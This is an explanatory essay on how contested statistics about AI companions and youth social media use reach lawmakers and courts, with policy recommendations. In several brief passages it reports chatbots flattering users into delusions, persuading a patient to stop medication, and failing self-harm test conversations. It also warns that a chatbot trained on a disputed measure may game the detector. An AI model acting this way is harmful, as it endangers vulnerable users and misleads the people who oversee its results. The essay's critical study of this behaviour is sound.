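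Some concern is justified even if lonely people seek out companions and the companions have no effect on them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected chats from 237 Character.AI users and found suicidal thoughts in 18 percent of the conversations in which people revealed the most about themselves. The users chose which chats to share, so the percentage doesn't describe Character.AI as a whole. But a product that attracts people in this state needs to respond to them well, whatever made them unhappy. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers are considering usage limits and referrals to human support. Referrals could help distressed users under any of the three explanations, while limits would reduce loneliness only if companions replace human contact.

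## How do these numbers get from a study into a law or a lawsuit?

A figure usually reaches a lawmaker indirectly. Researchers write a report, a press office summarises it, reporters work from the summary, and campaigners quote the version that suits them. A witness or politician then repeats the figure on the record, and others can cite that statement instead of the report.

The Common Sense Media figure that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion took this route in less than a year. The survey came out in July 2025. On 15 September, the day before a Senate hearing on chatbots, Keesing and Sunderland (2025), of the advocacy group Issue One, wrote in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that roughly one in three teenagers "rely on" companions for social interaction or relationships. The survey had asked about using or viewing companions in these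 ways, which a teenager could do without relying on them.

Common Sense Media's own witness quoted the 72 percent accurately at the hearing. He also explained that the term covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support (Torney, 2025, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). But his next sentence gave a similar number, that "7 in 10 teens report using AI chatbots", from a 2024 survey about generative AI of all kinds. A listener could easily confuse the two, which may be why Senator Murphy claimed six weeks later that "nearly 70 percent" of teenagers were replacing friends with chatbots.

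An Associated Press report on the hearing, which the radio station WIND carried as *Parents of teens who died by suicide after AI chatbot interactions*, said that more than 70 percent of teenagers were using chatbots "for companionship". In October, Senator Hawley said that more than seventy percent of children were "now using" them. After the committee vote on his bill the following spring, a Daily Caller News Foundation story quoted Hawley's sentence, and The Western Journal published the same passage. Readers who try to check the number will find a statement from the senator's office that names no survey.

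### Where exaggeration enters

Scientists often blame journalists for such changes. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, tested this by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, claims about humans based on animal studies, and causal claims based on correlations. The last kind matters most for the debate on chatbots and social media.

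In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the earlier study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. Their findings on causal claims closely matched the original results.

| Claims of cause based on correlations | Releases from 2011 | Releases from 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases that went further than the article | 33% | 27% |
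| News stories that did so, if the release had | 81% | 82% |
| News stories that did so, if the release hadn't | 18% | 16% |
| Exaggerated releases that got any coverage | 57% | 57% |
| Other releases that got any coverage | 50% | 56% |

In the first study, 81 percent of news stories based on an exaggerated press release were exaggerated, compared with 18 percent of stories based on a release without exaggeration. Exaggeration was only about 4.5 times as common in the first group, although Sumner and colleagues report an odds ratio of 20. Applying those rates to the 261 news stories in this part of the study gives about 105 exaggerated stories, roughly 75 of which followed an exaggerated release. So about seven in ten of the exaggerations were already in the press release, and the rest came from newsrooms or interviews.

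This link is itself a correlation. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office probably oversells it to reporters too, so a more careful release might not have changed every story. Sumner and colleagues also used the journal article as the baseline, which can itself exaggerate. The results for advice are less reliable than those for causal claims. In 2011, news stories gave stronger advice than the article far more often when the press release had done so, but Bratton and colleagues found no such link. They think this was partly because their definition counted a press officer's reminder not to eat too much chocolate as exaggerated advice.

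Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more coverage, but neither British study found a clear gain. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

Some of the same researchers then tried to improve the wording of press releases. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 312 releases from nine British press offices to different suggested edits, which the offices could refuse. The researchers suggested cautious verbs for some releases wherever the evidence was only a correlation, and for others a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of news stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52 percent when they hadn't. The main claims in the stories barely differed, and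 coverage didn't fall.

The gain was probably small because most press releases in the comparison group already had suitable wording. When the team sorted releases by their final wording, 60 percent of headlines based on well-worded releases matched the evidence, compared with 32 percent for the others. This comparison was not randomized, so the difference may partly reflect more careful scientists. Cautious wording did not reduce news coverage, which is the most useful result for press officers. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), reports that overstated causal claims became less common after the earlier research.

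This research covers only universities and journals. Advocacy groups and companies write press releases about their own surveys and data, often without a peer-reviewed article behind them, and they have more to gain from a particular reading. They could well exaggerate more often, but these studies didn't measure that.

### How a claim gains authority by repetition

Researchers can trace a claim by mapping which documents cite which. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) did this for the belief that a protein found in the brains of Alzheimer's patients also damages the muscles of people with a certain muscle disease. The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 paths supporting the belief. Papers that weakened the belief got too few citations, while papers with no data of their own multiplied the apparent support. Some authors cited a hypothesis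 as if it were an established fact. The same distortions appeared in applications for government research money.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced citations for the claims that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of its fresh water withdrawals, two numbers that guide policy on food and water. Among 3,693 documents, between 60 and 80 percent of citation paths ended at a source that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. Some authors also changed the meaning, for example by writing that irrigation "consumes" 70 percent of water, although much of the water farmers withdraw flows back.

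Hedges disappeared in about 9 percent of the citation paths. In about 8 percent, an author added an "approximately" that the source lacked, so repetition doesn't always make a claim bolder. A badly cited number may also still be correct. Puy and colleagues estimate that irrigation accounts for between 45 and 90 percent of water withdrawals, a range that includes the 70 percent figure, but the citations hid that uncertainty.

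Hawley's sentence is a dead end of this kind, and every article that quotes it adds another citation leading there. Nobody has mapped the full citation network for any of the numbers about chatbots.

### Did the number matter to the GUARD Act?

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains none of the disputed percentages. It lists five findings about what AI companions can do, including that they "can manipulate emotions" in ways that exploit minors' vulnerabilities, but gives no figure for how often they do it.

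The public case for the bill relied heavily on individual deaths. Three parents testified at the September hearing, alongside Torney and a psychologist (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). When the bill was launched, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley quoted five senators. Hawley and Murphy gave percentages, while Richard Blumenthal, Katie Britt and Mark Warner spoke only of incidents and the companies' conduct. According to Medill (2026), a news service run by journalism students at Northwestern University, Hawley presented the bill at the committee stage as a response to chatbots grooming children or driving them to suicide, and shared testimonials from families in the room.

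The committee voted 22 to 0. The bill would almost certainly have passed the committee even if the senators had heard instead that about one teenager in ten uses Character.AI. That is roughly two million people, and the bereaved parents would still have been in the room.

The number may have had an effect earlier, by helping the subject get a hearing or by making a ban seem proportionate. That is a plausible assumption, but confirming it would take evidence such as a staff memo, an amendment justified by the figure, or a senator's account of changing position. A high figure can also count against a ban, since a product that most teenagers have tried without obvious injury looks less like an emergency.

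An accurate estimate matters more for the design of the law. The original bill covered chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship or "therapeutic communication". The committee's version covers only chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship by showing affection, engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or presenting a lasting character that claims to be a sentient, fictional or social being. Depending on how courts read "emotional disclosures", the ban could affect mainly users of apps like Character.AI, or also the one in eight teenagers who turn to any chatbot for emotional support. The 72 percent figure doesn't measure the size of either group. The law would also burden adults, because chatbot companies would have to verify the age of all their users.

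The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A House version dates from 30 April. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, gives no usage figures either, but quotes a supporter's claim that chatbots "have already coerced children into committing suicide". The claim treats as settled something families were still trying to prove in court. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists rival measures that have also cleared a committee, including a CHATBOT Act.

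### California, and a survey publisher that sponsors bills

In California an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it proposes the bill and campaigns for it. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, arguing that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

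Eight days after the veto, Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, answered follow-up questions from US senators and copied the findings of AB 1064, which he called "legislation we sponsored", into his answers. The first finding is that companion chatbots "have already caused documented harms". The next two support this with two lawsuits over the suicides of teenage boys, and both summaries include the word "allegedly". So the families' allegations became a finding in a California bill, and the bill's sponsor then submitted that finding to the Senate as evidence. The allegations may be true, and both families had records of the conversations. But the finding gave the Senate no evidence beyond the lawsuits.

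The sponsor's double role doesn't make its survey false. Robb and Mann published their definition, their sample and many unflattering details, so anyone can check the retellings. The sponsor's interest shows in what it emphasizes and in claims that go beyond the evidence. For example, Torney told the Senate that it is "false and dangerous" to claim that companions can reduce loneliness, although trials have found at least short-term relief.

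Neither Californian bill seems to have depended on a percentage. Newsom objected to the scope of AB 1064, and a more accurate estimate of companion use would not have answered that objection.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies have the opposite interest and hold better data. OpenAI chose which figures to publish about suicidal users and about teenagers' time on ChatGPT, and outsiders can't recalculate them for a subgroup such as teenagers who chat past midnight.

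They also have trouble running their own tests. According to Torney's written answers, OpenAI's terms of service prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", and Meta's forbid users to override safety filters, which testers have to attempt. Common Sense Media tests anyway, and acknowledges that its assessments technically violate the rules of nearly every major platform. It rates OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Snap as cooperative, and Meta, Character.AI and Replika as uncooperative. Torney asked the senators to make companies publish how often their safety filters miss harmful content and how often they raise false alarms, broken down by age. Readers would need those error rates to interpret OpenAI's weekly estimate of suicidal users.

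The testers' numbers need the same care as the companies'. Torney testified that Meta's chatbot responded appropriately in only about one in five test conversations that clearly involved self-harm or suicide. Staff posing as 14-year-olds wrote those conversations, so the figure can't measure how often the chatbot fails real teenagers. But it shows that the failures happen, and a regulator could act on that without knowing how common they are.

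Both sides also have an interest in how "companion" is defined. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state bills to exempt some of their key products. A company that wants its general-purpose chatbot left out of a law has a reason to insist that it isn't a companion, while an advocate who wants it covered has a reason to count ChatGPT in a survey of companions. Ambrose, who opposes blanket bans and warns against moral panic, wants safeguards aimed at "documented harms". That test is reasonable only if the companies release their records, because they hold most of the evidence.

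### Australia's age limit

Australia went further than any American legislature in November 2024, when its parliament barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, told parliament that almost two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had viewed "extremely harmful content" online, including drug abuse, suicide or self-harm, and violence.

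The figure fits the law poorly. Half of that age range, the 16- and 17-year-olds, can still have accounts. "Online" also includes websites, games and private messages that the law doesn't cover, and a teenager who had seen a single violent video would answer yes. The figure measures exposure, so it can't show how many teenagers the content harmed or how many the age limit would protect.

In October 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". They argued it would do little to make the platforms safer and could cut young people off from support. A parliamentary inquiry into social media didn't recommend an age limit either. Some of the objectors' case was about the evidence, but much of it was about children's rights and whether a ban would work, and correcting a statistic wouldn't settle those questions.

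The lower house nevertheless passed the bill by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19. In a YouGov poll that month, 77 percent of Australians supported it. With both major parties and most voters in favour, it would very probably have passed even if Rowland had given a smaller number or none.

There is some direct evidence that a book influenced policy in Australia. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that he began working on an age limit after his wife read Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something. His state's proposal put pressure on the federal government. A politician can tidy up his own account afterwards, but it is still better evidence of influence than a number appearing in a speech. The book's argument rests partly on correlations like those Haidt's critics dispute, so the quality of the research probably did affect the policy, through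 one persuasive summary.

### What a court asks for

Legislators can rely on a wrong number when they vote, and no one has to correct it. In a lawsuit, the opposing side can question the expert who presents the number, and a judge can exclude unreliable expert evidence before a jury hears it.

In a civil suit over an injury, the family must show that the product more likely than not caused the harm to this particular person. Some American courts have used relative risk to decide this. If a risk factor multiplies the rate of an illness by R, then among people who were exposed to it and fell ill, the share who would otherwise have stayed well is about

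(R − 1) / R.

With R = 2, the formula gives one half, so the exposure is more likely than not to be the cause only if the relative risk is above 2. A federal appeals court applied that threshold in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. The claim that social media doubles the risk of depression or anxiety symptoms puts the relative risk exactly at the threshold, not above it. When its result is converted properly, the study behind that claim gives a relative risk of about 1.6, and the formula then gives 38 percent. In court, that error could decide a case.

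The formula assumes that the whole association is causal, which is doubtful for social media. It also treats every exposed person alike, and many courts accept individual evidence instead. In the suits over chatbots, there is no reliable estimate of relative risk. The families rely on transcripts, which can show what the chatbot wrote to a particular teenager, but they still have to persuade a jury that he would otherwise have lived.

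The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of hurting children. Under most state consumer protection laws, a state can win by proving that a company's statements were deceptive, without proving that its product made anyone ill. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week could therefore help show what the company knew when it described ChatGPT as safe, even if ChatGPT did not cause their distress.

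Lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents that legislators rarely get. Meta's unpublished 2020 experiment on leaving Facebook became public that way. But many disputes never produce such evidence. Some companies' terms send complaints to private arbitration, which Torney wants Congress to ban in cases involving minors. Other disputes end in a settlement, as the states' case against Meta did. A settlement, even one for $18 billion, shows what a company would pay to end a case, which depends on its legal costs and reputation as well as the strength of the evidence.

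Courts can also examine a statistic that legislators accepted when someone challenges the law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, finding that the psychological studies the state cited showed at best a correlation and tiny effects. The GUARD Act's last finding calls protecting children from AI companions "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase American courts use in their strictest test for restrictions on speech. If a judge applied that test, the government's lawyers would need evidence of harm that the bill's findings don't supply.

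## How should policymakers and safety researchers act on contested evidence?

Legislators have to decide what to do about chatbots and social media while researchers still disagree about the harm. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (Phillips and Goodman, 2004) points out that leaving the law unchanged is also a decision, and it can be the wrong one. People who accept the same studies also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a product that many users like.

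### The case for acting before proof

The most urgent version of this case came from a conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) says psychologists and civil society leaders attended. Chatterjee's NPR story, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026), adds lawyers and parents. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an independent blog's account of the meeting, quotes Dalia Hashad as saying, "We are in a public health emergency." Hashad works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and was a partner in the event.

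The participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, including mental illness and deaths, relationships, dependence and child development, but the blog's list of outcomes doesn't include an emergency. An emergency usually means a serious harm that is already common or spreading fast, and nobody has measured how often chatbots cause serious harm or whether it is becoming more common. Hashad added that even the companies don't understand the psychological damage their products can do. If that is right, she can't know that the damage amounts to an emergency either, though that would be a good reason to investigate quickly.

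The AI Psychological Research Coalition mixes research with campaigning. Fairplay (2026) announced its launch in February, when its name still included the word "Harms". According to SmarterArticles, the coalition plans to coordinate public relations support for research teams and policy groups. Many overstated causal claims start in press releases, so researchers who accept that help should check the wording of their releases themselves.

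There is a case for acting early even without an emergency, because children are using these products now, the worst outcomes are irreversible, and a ten-year study that starts today will report when today's 13-year-olds are adults. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, a Common Sense Media report, that many new state laws rest on the belief that companies must make a product safe for minors before they release it, not after a child comes to harm. Prinstein (2025), the psychologist who later helped convene the conference, urged senators at the hearing on chatbots to treat AI as a public health issue as well as a matter of computer science, productivity and national security.

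Some risks also justify action without evidence of harm to the average user. The scoping review *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* lists sextortion, cyberbullying and content that triggers self-harm among the things young people meet online. A legislator can act against sextortion without knowing whether social media lowers the average teenager's mood. The same review calls certain design features "inherently harmful" to every user, shortly after stating that weak methods still prevent robust causal claims. That limitation undermines the claim about every user, but not the list of risks young people meet online.

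In *Social media in children and young people*, Welsey‐Smith and Fleming (2025) accept that most links between social media and harm are small to moderate and that definitive conclusions may never come. They still argue that the difficulty of establishing cause "should not delay action", because small effects matter when nearly every teenager is exposed. Their evidence of urgency is weaker. They write that problematic use has risen 50 percent worldwide in four years, but they give no starting rate, and the report they cite covers only Europe, Central Asia and Canada.

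### The case against bans

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects more to the tools legislators have chosen than to taking action. A ban, Ambrose argues, takes a useful product from every child to protect a few. If a law requires companies to check every user's age, adults must identify themselves too, and chatbot companies collect more personal data. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation make the same objection to age checks.

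Ambrose also advises against warning labels, legal time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with people. The advice on sycophancy seems too hasty, because Psychiatric Times (2025) collected cases in which it apparently fed a delusion, and a company can make a chatbot less flattering without taking it away from anyone.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants governments to wait for proof before acting. Ambrose writes that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective regulation, and recommends both more research and measures for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. On the other side, Welsey‐Smith and Fleming criticise blanket bans for ignoring the benefits of social media and the harm from illicit workarounds, but suggest that governments consider narrower measures, such as turning off autoplay or recommendation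 algorithms on young people's accounts.

The two sides differ most on age checks, though less than it seems. Welsey‐Smith and Fleming want online age verification. Ambrose wants parents to be able to mark a device as a child's, so that apps with age-restricted content can check for the mark and nobody else has to prove their age. Fazlullah and colleagues report that California passed a similar law in October 2025, with support from Google and Meta. The law requires app stores and operating systems to pass on the age a parent has declared.

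### Hill's sliding standard

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, set out a position between these two in a 1965 lecture. He wanted "differential standards before we convict", meaning more evidence when a mistaken restriction would burden people more. Phillips and Goodman quote his three examples. On slight evidence, a government might restrict a drug for morning sickness. On fair evidence, it might make a workplace replace an oil that probably causes cancer with one that doesn't. The government would need very strong evidence to make people give up cigarettes or the fatty and sugary food they like.

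Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that fair evidence could justify replacing a workplace oil that probably causes cancer, but that making people give up cigarettes would require very strong evidence. A rule requiring chatbot companies to respond properly to suicidal users is like replacing the oil, because users lose little and the government can repeal it. Banning chatbots for everyone is like taking away cigarettes. Hill would presumably have put a ban for minors somewhere between the two, depending on what they would lose.

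Estimating that loss is difficult, as Hill's first example shows. He assumed that women could do without a morning sickness drug and that "no great harm" would follow if the evidence against it turned out to be wrong. Phillips and Goodman criticise him for dismissing the women's preferences, and note the irony that Bendectin, a popular morning sickness drug, was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated. Haidt and Rausch make a similar assumption when they argue that children would lose little by waiting until about 16 for social media.

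Phillips and Goodman argue that governments should weigh the expected gains and losses on the current evidence, then revise the decision as the evidence changes. They reject the common practices of waiting for a statistically significant result before regulating a product or restricting it until somebody proves it safe. Both practices let a lack of proof determine the decision and ignore the evidence regulators already have.

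### Why averages and rare disasters need different evidence

Most trials of chatbots and social media compare average scores. That is the right method for a common problem such as loneliness, but it can't detect a severe harm that affects one user in 100,000. In a trial of 1,000 people, half of whom get the product, the chance of seeing even one such case is about 0.5 percent. If all 1,000 people used the product, the chance would still be only about 1 percent.

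A trial with no serious incidents therefore rules out very little. If none of n users is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate all n users would go unharmed 5 percent of the time. For 500 users the limit is 600 cases per 100,000, which is 600 times the rate in this example. A trial of that size could have no serious incidents even if the product would cause tens of thousands among 10 million users. For the same reason, no company can show before release that a chatbot is free of rare harms, so a duty to make products safe in advance has to come with monitoring afterwards.

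A larger trial may still miss a chatbot's effect on a rare illness that also has other causes. If 20 people in 100,000 develop psychosis each year anyway and a chatbot adds one more, researchers would need about 32 million people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Case reports are more useful than trials when an outcome is otherwise almost unknown or its cause leaves a recognisable trace. In 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects from a small number of births because such defects were so rare. Depression is not rare and carries no trace of its cause, so 50 stories of depressed chatbot users are almost no evidence that chatbots caused it. Psychosis is also too common for a few cases to stand out, but transcripts can show where a delusion came from. Psychiatric Times describes a woman with severe mental illness whom ChatGPT persuaded to doubt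 her diagnosis and stop her medication, and a man with no history of mental illness whom a chatbot convinced that he was living in a simulation.

Chat logs show the order of events and what the chatbot wrote. Clinical records confirm the illness and may show whether it began before the person used a chatbot. Only company data can show how many other people had similar conversations and came to no harm, and without that number nobody can calculate a rate of harm.

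Governments require drug companies to monitor their products after release. The American Psychological Association (2025) found that chatbots such as Character.AI and ChatGPT had little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring of this kind. A shared system for reporting incidents would help, as long as people treat the number of reports as a reason to investigate, not as a rate of harm, because reports also rise when a subject is in the news.

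### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill's lecture also includes a famous list of nine things to consider when deciding whether a correlation reflects a cause. The table applies them to the claim that AI companions make people lonelier.

| Viewpoint | Question | Evidence on companions and loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | No. Session length explained about 1 percent of the variation in loneliness. |
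| Consistency | Do different methods agree? | Partly. Surveys and Reddit posts suggest harm, but short trials don't. |
| Specificity | Is the outcome tied to this exposure? | No. Loneliness has many causes. |
| Temporality | Does the exposure come first? | On one measure use predicted loneliness, and on another loneliness predicted use. |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | In some studies. In one survey heavier users had higher well-being. |
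| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes. Chatting can take time from other people. |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other known facts? | Yes, but so does the claim that companions have no effect. |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Not in trials of two or three weeks. |
| Analogy | Have similar exposures caused harm? | Perhaps social media, but researchers dispute that too. |

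On this evidence, the claim is possible but not established. The claim that a chatbot can deepen a particular person's delusion has stronger support. For example, the transcripts of Allan Brooks's chats provide evidence on both temporality and specificity. The two claims should be judged separately, but people who argue about whether "AI harms mental health" often combine them.

Strength matters because a strong association is hard to explain away. Researchers now measure this with the E-value, one of several newer tools that *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* uses alongside Hill's viewpoints. For a relative risk R, the E-value is

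R + √(R × (R − 1)).

The E-value is the smallest relative risk that an unmeasured factor would need with both the exposure and the outcome to produce the whole association. Smokers in Hill's data died of lung cancer at roughly ten times the rate of non-smokers, which gives an E-value of about 19.5. It is hard to think of a hidden trait tied that strongly to both smoking and cancer. The relative risk in the study behind "double the risk of depression" is about 1.6, which gives an E-value of about 2.6. Trouble at home might well make a teenager 2.6 times as likely to use social media heavily and to be unhappy.

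Hill's list can't settle a question of causation by itself. The asthma paper notes his warning that none of the nine considerations could bring "indisputable evidence" and that only temporality might be indispensable. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his denial that they were "hard and fast rules". Phillips and Goodman complain that teachers still present them as a checklist, with no method for deciding when each one is met or how to combine them. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* adds that some of the considerations can have little practical value.

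Consistency is the easiest of Hill's criteria to misjudge. He gave most weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. By that standard, ten more surveys of people who chose to use AI companions would add less than one year-long randomised trial.

### An invented decision

Even if researchers agreed on the chance that a harm is real, policymakers would still need to decide what to do about it. Every number in this example is invented. A companion app has 10 million users, and there is a 30 percent chance that it causes severe harm, such as suicide attempts or psychosis. If it does, it harms 2 users in every 100,000 a year, or 200 people. A crisis-response rule would make the company detect users in danger and direct them to human help, which would prevent 40 percent of the cases. The expected number averted is

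10,000,000 × 0.00002 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24 a year.

If the chance is 5 percent, the answer is 4. A ban would prevent only 80 percent of the cases, because some people would get around it, and it would remove all the benefits of the app.

To compare the two policies in a common unit, we can assume that preventing a severe case is worth $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use for a death. The last column shows how much a year of using the app would have to be worth to the average user for the two policies to be equally good. If it is worth more, the rule is better.

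| Chance that the harm is real | Cases averted by the rule | Cases averted by the ban | Extra cases averted by the ban | Break-even value per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 8 | 4 | $4 |
| 30% | 24 | 48 | 24 | $24 |
| 100% | 80 | 160 | 80 | $80 |

If the rule costs $2 million a year, it is worth having at all three probabilities, and even a 1 percent chance of harm would justify it. Legislators therefore don't need to settle whether the harm is real before they pass it, and the rule's design matters more. If the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of users, 10,000 people will be affected. Sending them a helpline number they didn't need would do little harm, but calling the police on them would do a lot.

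Whether the ban is the best choice depends on the chance of harm only if a year's use is worth between about $4 and $80 to the average user. At $200, the rule beats the ban even if harm is certain, while at $1 the ban wins even if the chance of harm is 5 percent. The value to users is therefore the first thing to study, ideally in a long trial that compares the app with whatever people would do without it.

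The app might also prevent some severe cases, as 30 of the Replika students believed it had for them. Suppose it prevents one a year for every 100,000 users. A ban would then result in 100 severe cases a year that the app would have prevented. Even a 24 percent chance of such an effect would be enough for the expected loss to cancel the ban's advantage over the rule. This comparison should also matter to people who refuse to weigh enjoyment against lives, because it has severe cases on both sides.

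The next most useful thing to know is how well the rule works. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the ban would avert only 6 more cases than the rule if the rule prevented 70 percent of cases instead of 40, but 42 more if it prevented 10 percent. Age also matters, because if teenagers faced five times the risk, their break-even value at a 30 percent chance would be $120 instead of $24, and a government could reasonably ban the app for them but not for adults.

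The calculation makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't remove it. The 30 percent is a judgement, and the 24 is an average of two possible outcomes, since the rule would prevent either about 80 cases a year or none. An advocate of a ban can get the desired answer by entering a low value for the benefits, and a company can do so by entering a high one. Legislators should ask both to publish their inputs, so that others can check whether changing an input changes the answer.

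### Rules for policymakers

- Open the source before quoting a number. The title *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* rests on OpenAI's estimated share of users, so it turns people into chats.
- State the denominator. Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state, and SmarterArticles reports that two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25 that is 8 to 16 percent. It isn't a figure for American children, and a speaker who leaves out "in one state" will make it sound like one.
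- Ask for the absolute effect as well as the relative one.
- Ask for the prediction interval when somebody cites a meta-analysis, because the average may not apply to the product in question.
- Check whether the number measures exposure or harm. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, cites a study for the Australian government in which about 70 percent of children aged 10 to 15 who used social media had seen harmful content, which is a measure of exposure.
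- Write a review date into the law, along with the outcome that will decide whether it continues.

The last rule works only if somebody collects data before the law takes effect. A government that starts measuring teenagers' sleep or self-harm after a ban has nothing to compare the results with. Governments can also learn more by introducing the law in some regions first, choosing them by lottery if possible. The editorial names France, Spain and Greece among the countries that intend to follow Australia. If they start at different times, researchers can compare the changes in each with those in countries that haven't yet acted.

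Reviews are also necessary because the products change. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a review of Australia's restrictions, warns that older studies may not reflect today's short videos, recommendation systems and AI-generated content. Studies of AI companions become outdated even faster. Companies had already replaced the language models tested in several of the best-known experiments by the time journals published the results.

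### Rules for safety researchers and AI companies

A company that publishes the share of its users in distress should also publish its detector's error rates and the number of conversations that clinicians checked. Whenever it introduces a new detector, it should keep the old one running for a while.

Researchers inside companies should preregister their tests, as academics do, and specify what outcome would count as failure. A public register of safety experiments and their results would help more than further blog posts about improvements.

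Companies can randomise product changes at a scale that no university can match. Severe outcomes may be too rare to measure even at that scale, but companies can count a more common warning sign. If a chatbot endorses an obvious delusion in conversations with 50 in 100,000 users each week, and a new version halves that rate, the company could detect the difference with about 94,000 users per group, instead of the 32 million in the psychosis example. If withholding the safer version seems wrong, the company can release it gradually to randomly chosen users and compare the groups before everyone has it. Counting warning signs is useful only if those signs do lead to harm, which someone has to check against clinical records.

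Outsiders need access to data as well as summaries. Chats are among people's most private records, so companies should not publish them. A company could instead let approved researchers analyse chats on its own computers, with the users' consent and without letting the researchers copy anything. It could also exempt safety testers from the terms of service that now forbid their work.

A company should avoid training a model to improve a number whose meaning is in dispute. If it trains a chatbot to lower the share of conversations that its detector marks as emotionally dependent, the chatbot may learn to turn lonely people away or to steer them from the words that trigger the detector. Either way, the share would fall and the company could report progress without helping anyone. Training the chatbot to reduce loneliness measured right after a chat could instead reward flattery. Companies can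 guard against these problems by keeping some measures out of training, such as clinicians' ratings or a survey of users three months later, and using them only to check the result.

### Do these demands help companies that want delay?

Campaigners can fairly object that rules like these suit companies that would rather not change. Checking a statistic's denominator takes time, companies can afford more statisticians than bereaved parents can, and tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research.

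A badly chosen standard of proof can also keep a question open for too long. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* criticises the Concussion in Sport Group, whose guidance many sports follow. The group doesn't recognise that repeated blows to the head cause a degenerative brain disease, a view it reached using a ranking of evidence designed for clinical decisions. Such rankings typically put randomised trials at the top, but researchers can't assign people to years of head injuries. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* makes a similar point about nursing homes, whose ownership researchers can't randomise. Researchers also can't assign children to grow up with or without an AI companion.

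The objection is right about that kind of standard, but the rules above apply to what people claim, not to whether they may act. In the invented example, a legislator could support the crisis-response rule while openly saying that the harm is probably not real. To discourage delay by the companies that hold the missing data, a legislature could also require them to publish their detectors' error rates by a fixed date and impose stricter safeguards on any company that doesn't.

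Companies can easily change the subject when critics cite weak numbers. Facebook could answer the claim about one in three teenage girls by disputing its denominator. That reply would not have worked against the 37 percent figure from its larger survey, because that figure was based on all the teenage girls who took part.
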